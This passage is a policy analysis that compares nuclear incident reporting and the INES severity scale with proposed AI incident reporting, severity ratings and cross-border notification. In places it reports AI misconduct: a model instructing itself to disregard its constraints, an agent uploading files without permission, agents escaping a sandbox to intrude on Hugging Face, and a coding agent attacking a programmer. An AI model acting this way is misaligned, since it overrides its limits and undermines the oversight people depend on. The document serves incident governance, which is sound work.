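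The proposal applies only to publicly released systems. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran on an unreleased model, so Ortega's regime would have covered at most a small part of that event. He notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too, and after the incidents of 2026, covering internal use looks more important than covering released systems.

### OpenAI's voluntary reports

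OpenAI has started to publish some events of this kind without being legally required to. On 16 September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, where a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. It also published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the process in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* as a way to report safety issues inside the company as well.

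According to *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026), the framework covers cases in which models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. In one of the first six cases, an unreleased research model told itself in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, in order to obtain a citation. OpenAI found all six during training or evaluation.

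Neither case appears to have injured anyone, so the laws in force would probably not have required a report. Reports of both are still useful because the cases may be precursors to more serious incidents. A model that writes itself new instructions may be weakening the restraints its developer trained into it, and an agent that uploads files without permission could do more damage with more sensitive files. Because OpenAI published the reports, other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own models. A confidential report to Cal OES, California's emergency office, would not have alerted them.

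In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more incidents but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). By 16 October the total was 19, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them "critical", yet it did not discover or disclose them until months later.

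That delay is a serious gap, because a precursor report should arrive while there is still time to fix the weakness, and a developer can release a new model within several months. A nuclear plant that discovers an old fault must report it by the same deadlines as a new one. OpenAI's commitment is voluntary, so no outside authority can penalise it for reporting a case late or leaving one out. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the process "remains internal and voluntary", though he considered it a step in the right direction and thought it could encourage other developers to do something similar.

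OpenAI also decides how serious each case is. It has an interest in giving mild ratings, although it has given two "critical" ones. The published criteria mainly describe what the model did. To judge how close a case came to disaster, an outsider also needs to know which safeguards failed, which ones remained and whether those would have worked.

The total of 19 is not enough to calculate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. A researcher would also need to know how many times agents ran and how carefully the company looked for problems. A rise in reports could mean that the models are getting worse or that the monitoring is getting better. Nuclear reports are ambiguous in the same way, but the NRC at least knows how many reactors are running.

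### Would a low threshold flood the regulator?

The main objection to condition triggers is that they would give officials too many trivial reports to handle. Early nuclear reporting gives this some support. In the first precursor study for the NRC, Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, fewer than 1 in 100. Davis-Besse was one event among thousands, and the NRC did not yet have a programme to pick out the dangerous ones.

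US nuclear plants now make few telephone calls to report non-emergency events. In its analysis of the draft rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used data from 2017 to 2022 and expected 2.3 such calls per reactor per year, including calls that plants later withdrew. With just over 90 reactors in the country, that is about four calls a week.

The calls also cost little. The NRC allows four hours of a plant's staff time for a call about a contaminated person and 80 hours for a written report on the same event. It estimated that the draft rule would save plants and governments a net $8.1 million over the remaining life of the current reactors, before discounting. Over 1,431 reactor-years of operation, that is less than $6,000 per reactor per year.

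The NRC reached this position by relaxing a stricter rule. Its first immediate-notification rule, issued in 1980 after Three Mile Island, required plants to report 12 types of event within an hour. Later amendments dropped several categories and allowed four or eight hours for most of the others. To receive the calls, the agency had a duty officer available 24 hours a day and a dedicated telephone line to the plants, according to its *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*.

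Nuclear plants have to call the NRC when certain safeguards work as intended, for example when the protection system shuts down a reactor. An AI regulator could not copy this rule unchanged, because a developer may run millions of agents and a sandbox may block forbidden requests thousands of times a day. Reports of every block would be useless, so the duty to report would have to cover only safeguards that failed. It could also exempt the failure of one monitor if a second one caught the agent, much as the NRC exempts a single faulty component with a working duplicate. The developer could first send a few lines and write a full report only if the event turned out to be serious.

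These limits would reduce the number of reports, although nobody knows by how much. Even a small office could handle OpenAI's 19 published cases, but those are only the cases the company found and chose to publish. A regulator could begin with the largest developers, count the reports for a year and then adjust the list.

The opposite risk is that officials will relax the duty too far once reports become routine. In February 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002* (2026) told inspectors to stop citing plants for failing to make five kinds of call, including calls about faults that could have prevented a safe shutdown. The memorandum referred to executive actions directing agencies to reduce burdens on energy producers, and concluded that the change would not harm safety. The change was to last until 23 November 2026 or until a new rule abolished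 the duties, whichever came first.

The NRC kept some condition triggers. Plants still had to submit written reports on most of the same events within 60 days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*, part of the separate 2026 rules for new types of reactor, requires immediate calls. The NRC also keeps its own inspectors at nuclear plants, who may learn of an event even if the operator does not call. AI developers have no government inspectors on site, so a regulator that dropped a category of report would probably have no other reliable way to find out about those events.

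## The nuclear severity scale and an AI counterpart

Nuclear authorities use INES, a scale from 0 to 7, to tell the public how bad an event was. OpenAI rated two of its own incidents "critical", but readers cannot use one company's label to compare its incidents with those at another company.

### How INES assigns a level

National authorities rate events using the rules in the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). The scale's designers intended severity to rise about tenfold with each level, so a Level 7 accident would be roughly 1,000 times as severe as one at Level 4.

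| Level | Name | Release, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | None | Event with no safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | None | Safeguards slightly weakened |
| 2 | Incident | None | Worker exceeds the annual legal dose |
| 3 | Serious incident | None | Worker suffers a radiation burn |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | One person dies from radiation |
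| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | More than about 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986 |

A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. Some substances are more dangerous than others, so raters convert everything that escapes into the equivalent amount of iodine-131. Caesium-137 counts 40 times as much as iodine-131 and plutonium-239 10,000 times as much, while noble gases such as xenon count for practically nothing.

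Authorities rate an event on three criteria and keep the highest rating. Only the first criterion, people and the environment, can reach Level 7. For large accidents, authorities use the amount of radioactive material released instead of the doses people received, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident. For smaller events, they use the doses and the number of people exposed. One death from radiation puts an event at Level 4, four deaths at Level 5 and more than 30 at Level 6.

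The second criterion covers the barriers inside a plant and allows a rating of up to Level 5. It applies when, for example, a reactor core melts but the containment building holds in the radioactive material. Three Mile Island was rated Level 5 because its core melted.

The third criterion is defence in depth, the use of several independent safeguards so that no single failure causes an accident. It covers events in which safeguards failed but nobody was harmed. The IAEA explains that without this criterion, all such events would be rated Level 0 and the public could not tell serious ones from trivial ones. The agency caps the criterion at Level 3, and sets a lower cap for activities that could never cause a large accident, such as transporting a small radioactive source for medical use.

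For a running reactor, the rating depends on whether the event required the safeguards to operate, how degraded they were and how often such events occur. At other facilities, raters count the independent safeguards that remained and consider how bad the accident would have been without them. In either case, they can add a level if a single fault disabled several safeguards, or if procedures or safety culture were poor. The storm night described earlier would fall between 0 and 3, and a faulty relay in both generators could raise its rating by a level.

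### Who assigns the rating, and what it is not for

The country where an event happens rates it and chooses who assigns the rating. The plant's operator often knows most about the event, but the public may not trust the operator to rate it. In its 2014 guidance, the IAEA acknowledged that operators may feel pressure to choose a low rating, and regulators to choose a higher one than the facts justify. Sharing information between countries is voluntary, but the IAEA encourages them to tell each other about events at Level 2 and above, within 24 hours if possible.

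The IAEA warns against other uses of the ratings besides emergency response. Countries should not use them to compare the safety of plants or nations, because serious events are too rare for meaningful statistics and countries differ in how they publish minor ones. The ratings are also not meant to determine what a plant must report. Countries should not use them to choose which events to study, since engineers can learn from an event at Level 0. The IAEA also warns that if managers treat ratings as a measure of performance, their staff will have a reason to argue for lower ones.

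INES also excludes military activities, malicious acts and other security events. This exclusion would be awkward to copy for AI, because many of the incidents of 2026 were intrusions into other organisations' computers. The designers of an AI scale would have to decide whether an agent that hacks a company during a test has caused an accident or a security event.

### Fukushima: from 4 to 5 to 7

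On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power that the Fukushima Daiichi plant needed to cool its reactors. Japanese authorities rated the accident three times over the next month.

Japanese authorities rated the Fukushima Daiichi accident Level 4 on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) on 12 March 2011, because radioactivity at the plant's boundary had exceeded legal limits. Their report to the IAEA gave no radiation measurements, according to *Radiation Leak At Fukushima-Daiichi Rated INES Level 4* (Dalton, 2011).

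Six days later they raised the rating to Level 5. *INES Ratings on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (2011), by the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then Japan's nuclear regulator, gives the reasoning for each criterion. NISA believed that the loss of cooling had damaged the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3, so it gave each unit a 5 for barriers. It also gave each a 3, the maximum, for defence in depth. For people and the environment it wrote "TBD", although radioactive material was still leaking. The 5 for barriers was the highest score NISA had assigned, so it set the overall rating.

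The rating rose to Level 7 on 12 April, once NISA had an estimate of the total release. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), from the ministry that housed NISA, sets out the figures. NISA estimated that 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137 had escaped into the air. The conversion to iodine is simple:

6,100 × 40 = 244,000

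244,000 + 130,000 = 374,000

METI gave the total as 370,000 terabecquerels, more than seven times the Level 7 threshold of 50,000. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission estimated 630,000 by working backwards from radiation measurements. The new rating also treated the three reactors as a single event, whereas NISA had previously rated each one separately, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011). Even a third of the 370,000 total would have exceeded the threshold, so combining the reactors did not determine the rating.

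The accident's rating on 12 April implied an event 100 times worse than its rating on 18 March. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) explains that the rating changed because new data on the release showed officials how bad the accident already was, not because of conditions at the plant.

Denis Flory, then the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, said at a conference in 2012 that INES had not played its part as a communications tool during the accident, according to Dalton (2012), *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*.

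The IAEA later concluded that Japanese officials could have announced "at least Level 3" in the first days, when the evidence was consistent with anything from Level 3 to Level 7, and explained that they were still measuring the release. Once they knew that the cores had melted, they could have said "at least Level 5". A minimum rating is less satisfying than a single number, but officials do not have to retract it if the accident turns out to be worse.

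### Criticisms of the scale

Fukushima's rating took 32 days to reach its final level, a long time for a scale meant for prompt communication. It is harder to establish whether self-interest contributed to the delay. The regulator, NISA, belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, but a regulator without such ties would also have needed an estimate of the release to assign that level.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), a statistical study of 174 nuclear accidents, questions the IAEA's independence more broadly because the agency both promotes and regulates nuclear energy. It also objects that the agency publishes no historical database of INES ratings. The study had INES levels for only 72 of its accidents. The conflict of interest probably matters more at the national level, because countries assign the ratings.

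The ceiling at Level 7 is a clearer defect. METI put Chernobyl's release at 5.2 million terabecquerels and Fukushima's at about a tenth of that, yet both accidents are rated Level 7. If the tenfold bands continued upwards, Level 8 would begin at 500,000 terabecquerels and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would just reach Level 9, and Fukushima would be at Level 7 or 8, depending on whose estimate is used.

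David Smythe, a geophysicist, proposed a replacement that works like the magnitude scale for earthquakes. It has decimals and no upper limit. If *R* is the release in terabecquerels of iodine-131, his published figures fit the formula:

*M* = log₁₀(20 × *R*)

Chernobyl scores 8.0. Smythe's *Appendix* (2011) gives Fukushima 7.2, based on a later estimate of 770,000 terabecquerels.

Smythe's magnitudes often disagree with INES. The 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan was rated Level 4 and has a magnitude of about 1.6, while the 2003 accident at Paks in Hungary was rated Level 3 and has a magnitude of 3.9. Paks therefore released about 200 times as much radioactivity despite its lower rating. Tokaimura is a weak example of the disagreement, because radiation killed two workers there and a single death is enough for Level 4. Paks is more troubling because its magnitude implies a release of about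 400 terabecquerels, which is enough for Level 4 unless most of it was noble gas.

Smythe's most striking result is less secure. His *Nuclear accidents*, a polemical summary for general readers, places four catastrophes at least 100 times above every other accident, but only two of them, Chernobyl and Fukushima, clearly belong there. The other two are Three Mile Island and Kyshtym. He puts Three Mile Island at 7.9, almost level with Chernobyl, by assuming a release ten times the NRC's figure. Official investigators found that nearly all of that release was noble gas, which counts for very little on INES. For Kyshtym, where a tank of nuclear waste exploded, he assumes a million terabecquerels. The IAEA's manual works through a very similar explosion, and its figures come to about 20,500.

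His scale also cannot rate an event that released nothing. It would have had no number for the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977.

Wheatley and colleagues measured severity by cost instead. They added up property damage, evacuation, clean-up, lost production, fines and compensation, plus $6 million for each death. Fukushima accounted for about 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents. They calculated that it would need to be between Level 10 and Level 11 for INES levels to be consistent with these costs. It would be no higher than Level 8 on an extended scale based on the amount of radioactivity released. The levels differ because the release includes only what escaped from the plant, while cost also depends on how many people lived nearby, how much the government spent on clean-up and what the land was worth.

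### Severity scales for AI

The nearest thing to an official set of severity levels is in the OECD's definitions of AI incidents, which distinguish an AI hazard, a serious AI hazard, an AI incident, a serious AI incident and an AI disaster. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to one of these harms or to a disaster. A disaster disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

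The definitions do not rank a serious hazard, such as an agent nearly shutting down a power grid, against an incident, such as a chatbot causing someone a small loss. INES places near misses and actual harm on the same scale, so a plant that loses almost all its safeguards can reach Level 3, above a worker's overexposure at Level 2.

The OECD's top category also depends on how well people respond. An AI-caused blackout could be a disaster in a poorer city but might not be in a city that copes with it easily. INES avoids this problem for large accidents by rating the radioactive release instead of the doses people receive.

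*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies numerical severity levels to real cases. The researchers developed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They used harm categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose AI Risk Repository also provides severity scales. On the scale they applied, Level 4 is "severe" and Level 5 is "catastrophic". They tested the criteria on ten incidents and decided that five called for international coordination, two called for an alert to other countries, and three needed no international response.

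The severity levels worked badly for psychological harm and sexual deepfakes. One incident involved about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Distress and loss of dignity did not match the descriptions of the higher levels, so the incident scored 3 in several categories without reaching 4 in any. The researchers had no rule for combining the category scores, yet they put the images' combined severity at 4 to 5, which is not quite consistent.

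INES partly addresses this problem by accounting for the number of people exposed. If a dose is too low to cause immediate injury, the rating rises by one level when 10 or more people receive it and by two when 100 or more do. An AI scale could count victims similarly, but its designers would first have to decide how to rate a single fake image.

The first part of *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, defines a short record that points to a database or other resource. The record has fields for details such as the resource's name, address, contact and access conditions, but none for severity. A second part specifies the incident record itself, based on the OECD's reporting model.

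| | INES | OECD definitions | Gomez and colleagues | ETSI, first part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Levels 0 to 7 | Five categories | Levels up to 5 | None |
| What decides the step | Highest of three criteria | Kind of harm, actual or plausible | Harm in each category | Not applicable |
| Numerical thresholds | Release, dose and number of people | None | Some, by category | Not applicable |
| Near misses | Up to Level 3 | Separate hazard categories | Separate test that can lead to an alert | Not applicable |
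| Who rates | Country where the event happened | Not specified | The researchers, as a trial | Nobody |

None of these three AI schemes is modelled directly on INES or is as detailed. The INES manual is about 200 pages long, with conversion factors, flowcharts and dozens of worked examples, so that officials in different countries can rate the same event the same way. Two officials with only the OECD's definitions could easily disagree about whether harm to a community was serious, and the OECD calls that judgement highly dependent on context.

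### An illustration: one incident, two ratings

The following ratings of the Hugging Face intrusion are invented to show how the method would work. No authority has issued them.

The Hugging Face intrusion can first be rated by harm. Nobody died, but Wheatley and colleagues value a death at $6 million, so a loss of that size can be treated as Level 4, the INES level for one death. Each tenfold smaller loss then ranks one level lower, so Level 3 starts at $600,000, Level 2 at $60,000 and Level 1 at $6,000. The intrusion is at Level 2 if the company spent $500,000 on investigating and rebuilding, and at Level 1 if it spent $50,000. Neither figure includes the stolen private data, because there is no agreed price for it.

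To rate the event by its safeguards, suppose that an event is at Level 3 if at most one independent safeguard worked, at Level 2 if two did and at Level 1 if three did. OpenAI's sandbox failed, and its monitoring raised the alarm only after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. OpenAI could have shut the agents down, but nobody knew there was a reason to. Only Hugging Face's own defences worked, so the event is at Level 3. The agents' shared escape route and OpenAI's missed warnings would justify adding a level, but an event judged by its safeguards cannot be rated above Level 3.

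The two ratings are one or two levels apart. Each level represents a tenfold increase in severity, so the higher rating implies an incident 10 to 100 times as severe as the lower one does. Under the INES rule, the higher rating would be reported to the public.

The higher rating depends on an assumption about what the agents could have done. INES allows Level 3 for lost safeguards only if a complete failure could have caused an accident at Level 5 or above. Someone who thinks these agents could never have done that much harm would apply a lower cap, perhaps Level 2, and the two ratings might then agree. Experts disagree widely about how likely an escaped agent is to cause a catastrophe, so they would also disagree about the cap.

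Gomez and colleagues found a similar gap in one of their test cases, a database left exposed on a platform for AI agents. They scored it at 2 to 3 for the harm done and 4 to 5 for the harm attackers could have caused. INES would have given the potential harm less weight, because it caps near misses below the level of any accident. The cap makes it clear to the public whether anyone was hurt, but it also ranks an event that nearly became a catastrophe below one that killed a single person.

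### What AI has no unit for

Nuclear raters can add up releases from different substances and reactors because the releases share a physical quantity. Raters can estimate it from instruments and models, and other experts can check their work. AI harms such as a deleted patient record, a stolen password and a fake sexual image have no such quantity in common.

The number of actions an AI took is a poor measure of an incident's severity, even though developers' logs contain it. Most of the roughly 17,000 actions that Hugging Face recorded may have been harmless, while one command from one agent can delete a hospital's files. The computing power used to train a model is also easy to count, but it describes the model before the incident rather than what happened during it.

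Wheatley and colleagues chose money as their measure because it can cover many kinds of harm, but people disagree about how to convert harm into money. California's definition of a catastrophic risk uses thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, which imply about $20 million per casualty, over three times the figure in the nuclear study. Costs also take months or years to emerge, so a rating based on them would probably come even later than Fukushima's did.

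A scale could instead use several measures without a common unit. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which set separate thresholds for the share or number of customers affected, the duration, the number of countries involved and the financial loss. The thresholds include 100,000 clients and 24 hours. Officials can check such figures within days. These thresholds would suit an incident in which an AI agent takes down a payment system, but they would miss one in which a model gives one person useful help with a biological weapon.

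Some harms do not come from a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. No particular conversation marks the start, and the estimate does not measure how many of these people the chatbot has harmed. INES also handles slow harm poorly, since it rates a person's cumulative overexposure at Level 1. For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the rate and raising the alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

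The lower half of an AI scale would be easier to build than the upper half, because rating an event by which safeguards failed does not require a common unit of harm. Developers could record within hours whether containment, monitoring and shutdown had worked. Regulators would still have to agree which safeguards count as independent and how much harm each kind of system could do if all its safeguards failed.

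## Notifying other countries

A report to a national regulator warns people in other countries only if somebody passes it on. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told no one abroad. On Monday morning, a monitor at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected rising radioactivity on workers walking through it, and the plant evacuated part of its site.

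Jensen and Lindhe, in *Monitoring the fallout*, describe how Sweden worked out where the fallout came from. Raised readings all along the east coast showed that Forsmark was not the only place affected. The defence research institute's measurements pointed to a reactor accident rather than a bomb. Calculations of the air's path pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, and the Swedes first suspected a Lithuanian plant because it was much closer than Chernobyl. It helped that Sweden already had about 25 ground stations, set up at the end of the 1950s to follow fallout from weapons tests.

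Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time magazine. At nine that evening, nearly three days after the explosion at Chernobyl, a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement that confirmed an accident had damaged a reactor but gave no information about radiation.

Exactly five months after the explosion, 94 government delegations adopted the Early Notification Convention by consensus. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that negotiators had finished it in an unusually short four months and that 50 countries signed at once. Negotiators started from the IAEA's 1984 guidelines, which the Soviet Union had helped draft, though it still kept quiet in April 1986. When a reporter asked what difference the treaty would have made, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference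 between guidelines and an obligation".

Countries reached consensus by agreeing to a narrow duty to notify. The Netherlands wanted countries to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, even if no contamination seemed likely to cross a border. The conference left that idea to the IAEA's board. Its resolution adopting the treaty, IAEA (1986), only noted that several states wanted wider notification. The Convention now has 136 parties, including Euratom and the World Health Organization (WHO), according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

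### What the Convention requires

Article 1, in the text reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires notification only for actual or likely releases that could cross a border and matter for radiation safety in another state. These conditions trigger the duty even if nobody has been hurt.

The Convention does not specify how large a release must be to require notification. The country where the accident happens judges this first, at the point when it has the most reason to be optimistic. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, blamed the delay over Chernobyl on officials who had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave Soviet territory. A government could offer the same excuse under the Convention, but the excuse would be weaker because the Convention also covers accidents that "may result" in a release across a border.

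The list of facilities covers any reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites, transport, and radioactive materials used in medicine, in industry or to power spacecraft. It also covers facilities run by companies under the state's jurisdiction, so the government's duty to notify applies even when a plant is private.

The state must first give the nature, time and place of the accident "forthwith". It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, measurements outside the plant and the steps it is taking to protect people. It must update this information as the emergency develops and answer affected countries' questions as far as reasonably practicable.

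The notice goes to the countries that may be affected and to the IAEA, which forwards it to its members and supplies the details on request. The Convention gives the agency no power to inspect the site or verify the notice. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all hours.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to report only the accidents covered by Article 1, according to the IAEA's summary of the same name. Accidents with nuclear weapons are not among them. Many governments objected to this gap, so the five states that then had nuclear weapons pledged to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour, according to the Los Angeles Times. Article 3 lets states report other accidents if they choose.

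The Convention sets no penalty for late or missing notice. If countries cannot settle a dispute by negotiation within a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country may opt out of both when it joins. A country may supply details in confidence, which limits how others can use them. The main pressure on a government to give notice is probably the chance that its neighbours will detect the release anyway.

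### Late, disputed and missing notices

Japan told the IAEA about the emergency at Fukushima Daiichi on the day it began. Three weeks later, on 4 April 2011, the plant's operator started to release about 11,500 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the Pacific to make room for water that was far more contaminated. South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan held that the discharge posed no significant danger to other countries, so the Convention did not require notice. The two countries could not settle the dispute by referring to the Convention, because it does not define a significant release.

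In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent nuclear fuel. The amounts were too small to endanger health there. France's nuclear safety institute estimated that between 100 and 300 terabecquerels had escaped somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. Researchers suspected the Mayak reprocessing plant in Russia, but Russia's state nuclear company denied having had an accident. Although monitoring showed that a release had occurred and roughly where, no country has declared an accident.

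The Nyonoksa case is even harder to fit to the treaty. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range on the White Sea killed at least five people, and radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. American officials attributed the explosion to a nuclear-powered missile. The treaty's phrase "any nuclear reactor wherever located" could include a reactor in a missile, but the release also had to matter for safety abroad, and there is no public evidence that it did. In the following days, several Russian stations in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data, a sign that even radiation monitoring depends partly on the cooperation of the country being monitored.

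### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, leave less to a government's judgement. They list diseases that a government must report to the WHO even if only one person has caught them. Gomez and colleagues give smallpox, SARS and new forms of human influenza as examples.

For other events, officials answer four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.

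The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, such as the press, and ask the government concerned to verify them. This proved useful at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the disease was too new to be on the list. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a public notice about pneumonia cases from Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked for information the next day, and Chinese officials supplied some on 3 January. The regulations have no fines for failing to report either, but a government that doesn't report an event can at least expect the WHO to ask about it.

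An AI agreement could use both a list and the four questions. The list would cover dangers that experts can already name, such as the theft of a leading model's weights, and the questions would cover dangers they did not foresee.

### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria that extend this idea to AI incidents. The criteria are applied in sequence, and the possible results are *escalate* (international coordination), *alert* (a warning or help for other countries) and *discard* (no international response).

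1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military uses? The researchers propose none of their own and follow existing laws.
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
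5. Has harm in a recognised category reached Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If harm was narrowly avoided, did the near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? If so, send an alert.

The researchers then worked through ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available and how different facts would have changed the result.

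| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China use Claude for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok users create sexual deepfakes in bulk | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
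| Coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign below the severity threshold |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Military use of AI to select targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
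| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked, cross-border and hard to reverse |
| Network of websites feeds Russian disinformation into AI training data | Escalate | Linked, cross-border and hard to reverse |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. The test is modest because the researchers applied their own criteria and had no independent set of correct answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results.

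The ricin case also shows how escalation could be delayed. AI help with such a weapon is meant to trigger escalation immediately, but officials must first decide whether AI was a cause, and investigators in the middle of a terrorism case may not know that for weeks. A preliminary alert marked "AI involvement unconfirmed" seems safer than discarding the case, and the criteria already allow for different levels of confidence about causation.

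### Four faults in the existing rules

Through the exercise, Gomez and colleagues identified four faults in current reporting rules, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. One is that the rules require confirmed harm even when the danger calls for earlier action. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but will not see what the thieves do next. The researchers would allow early escalation when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single organisation can see both the events leading to the harm and the harm itself.

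Judging each incident alone is also a mistake, because each of the Grok deepfakes might then rank as minor or moderate. EU rules already require financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, refers to a single incident.

Some thresholds are also too hard to apply under pressure. Before a developer can report a breach of fundamental-rights law, it has to identify the relevant laws, decide what would break each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion are easy to understand but exclude a wide range of harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of an attack that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm but meets neither threshold.

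The last fault is that the test for cross-border effects doesn't work for continuing harms. If chatbots are making some users ill in every country, the test is always met, so officials would have to notify other countries constantly or never. The researchers suggest watching for abnormal changes instead, but that requires companies to measure the same thing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be combined, because OpenAI counts users who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025.

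The work was a collaboration with The Future Society, a non-profit that studies AI governance. One of its researchers had earlier distinguished AI incidents from emergencies and crises, and argued that governments should prepare for crises. Gomez and Machado (2026) point out in a summary for general readers, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems. An international scheme that relied only on developers' reports would miss this class of incident, which it ought to escalate, so they recommend formal links with the bodies that already look for such campaigns.

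### What governments have built so far

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, has published two long reports on international cooperation, written mainly by Chinese researchers, with contributors from several other countries. One of them, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), argues for a system centred on the United Nations. It cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor based on news coverage, so they partly reflect growing press interest.

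The same report cites 11,079 cyber incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in a year. Of these, 322 (about 3%) affected several member states. Not all of the incidents involved AI, but if AI incidents followed a similar pattern, a duty to report only cross-border events would produce far fewer notices than national reporting does.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Only about a quarter had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. More than half took part reliably in international bodies and standards work, but fewer than 30% had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

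The sample is small, and 13 of the 24 countries are rich. The method would also miss confidential channels between governments, which may carry the most sensitive warnings. But a channel between two allies does not help a third country whose hospital or power company is at risk.

The 2026 report recommends specialist contact points in each country, common reporting fields, agreed response deadlines and joint exercises. Its model for the exercises is Polaris II, which the WHO ran in April 2026 to test how information and staff would move between countries during a disease outbreak. A similar exercise for AI incidents could show whether contact points answer at night.

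The researchers look to the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) for the reporting fields. It proposed 29 items of information that countries could collect in compatible form while adapting the rest to their own laws. Compatibility is a problem. Zhang and colleagues explain that Chinese guidelines sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, whereas the EU's definition has four kinds of harm and no severity levels. China's national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics since February 2025, so Chinese officials might well have information to send. A shared form would help other countries understand that information, but no country would be obliged to send it.

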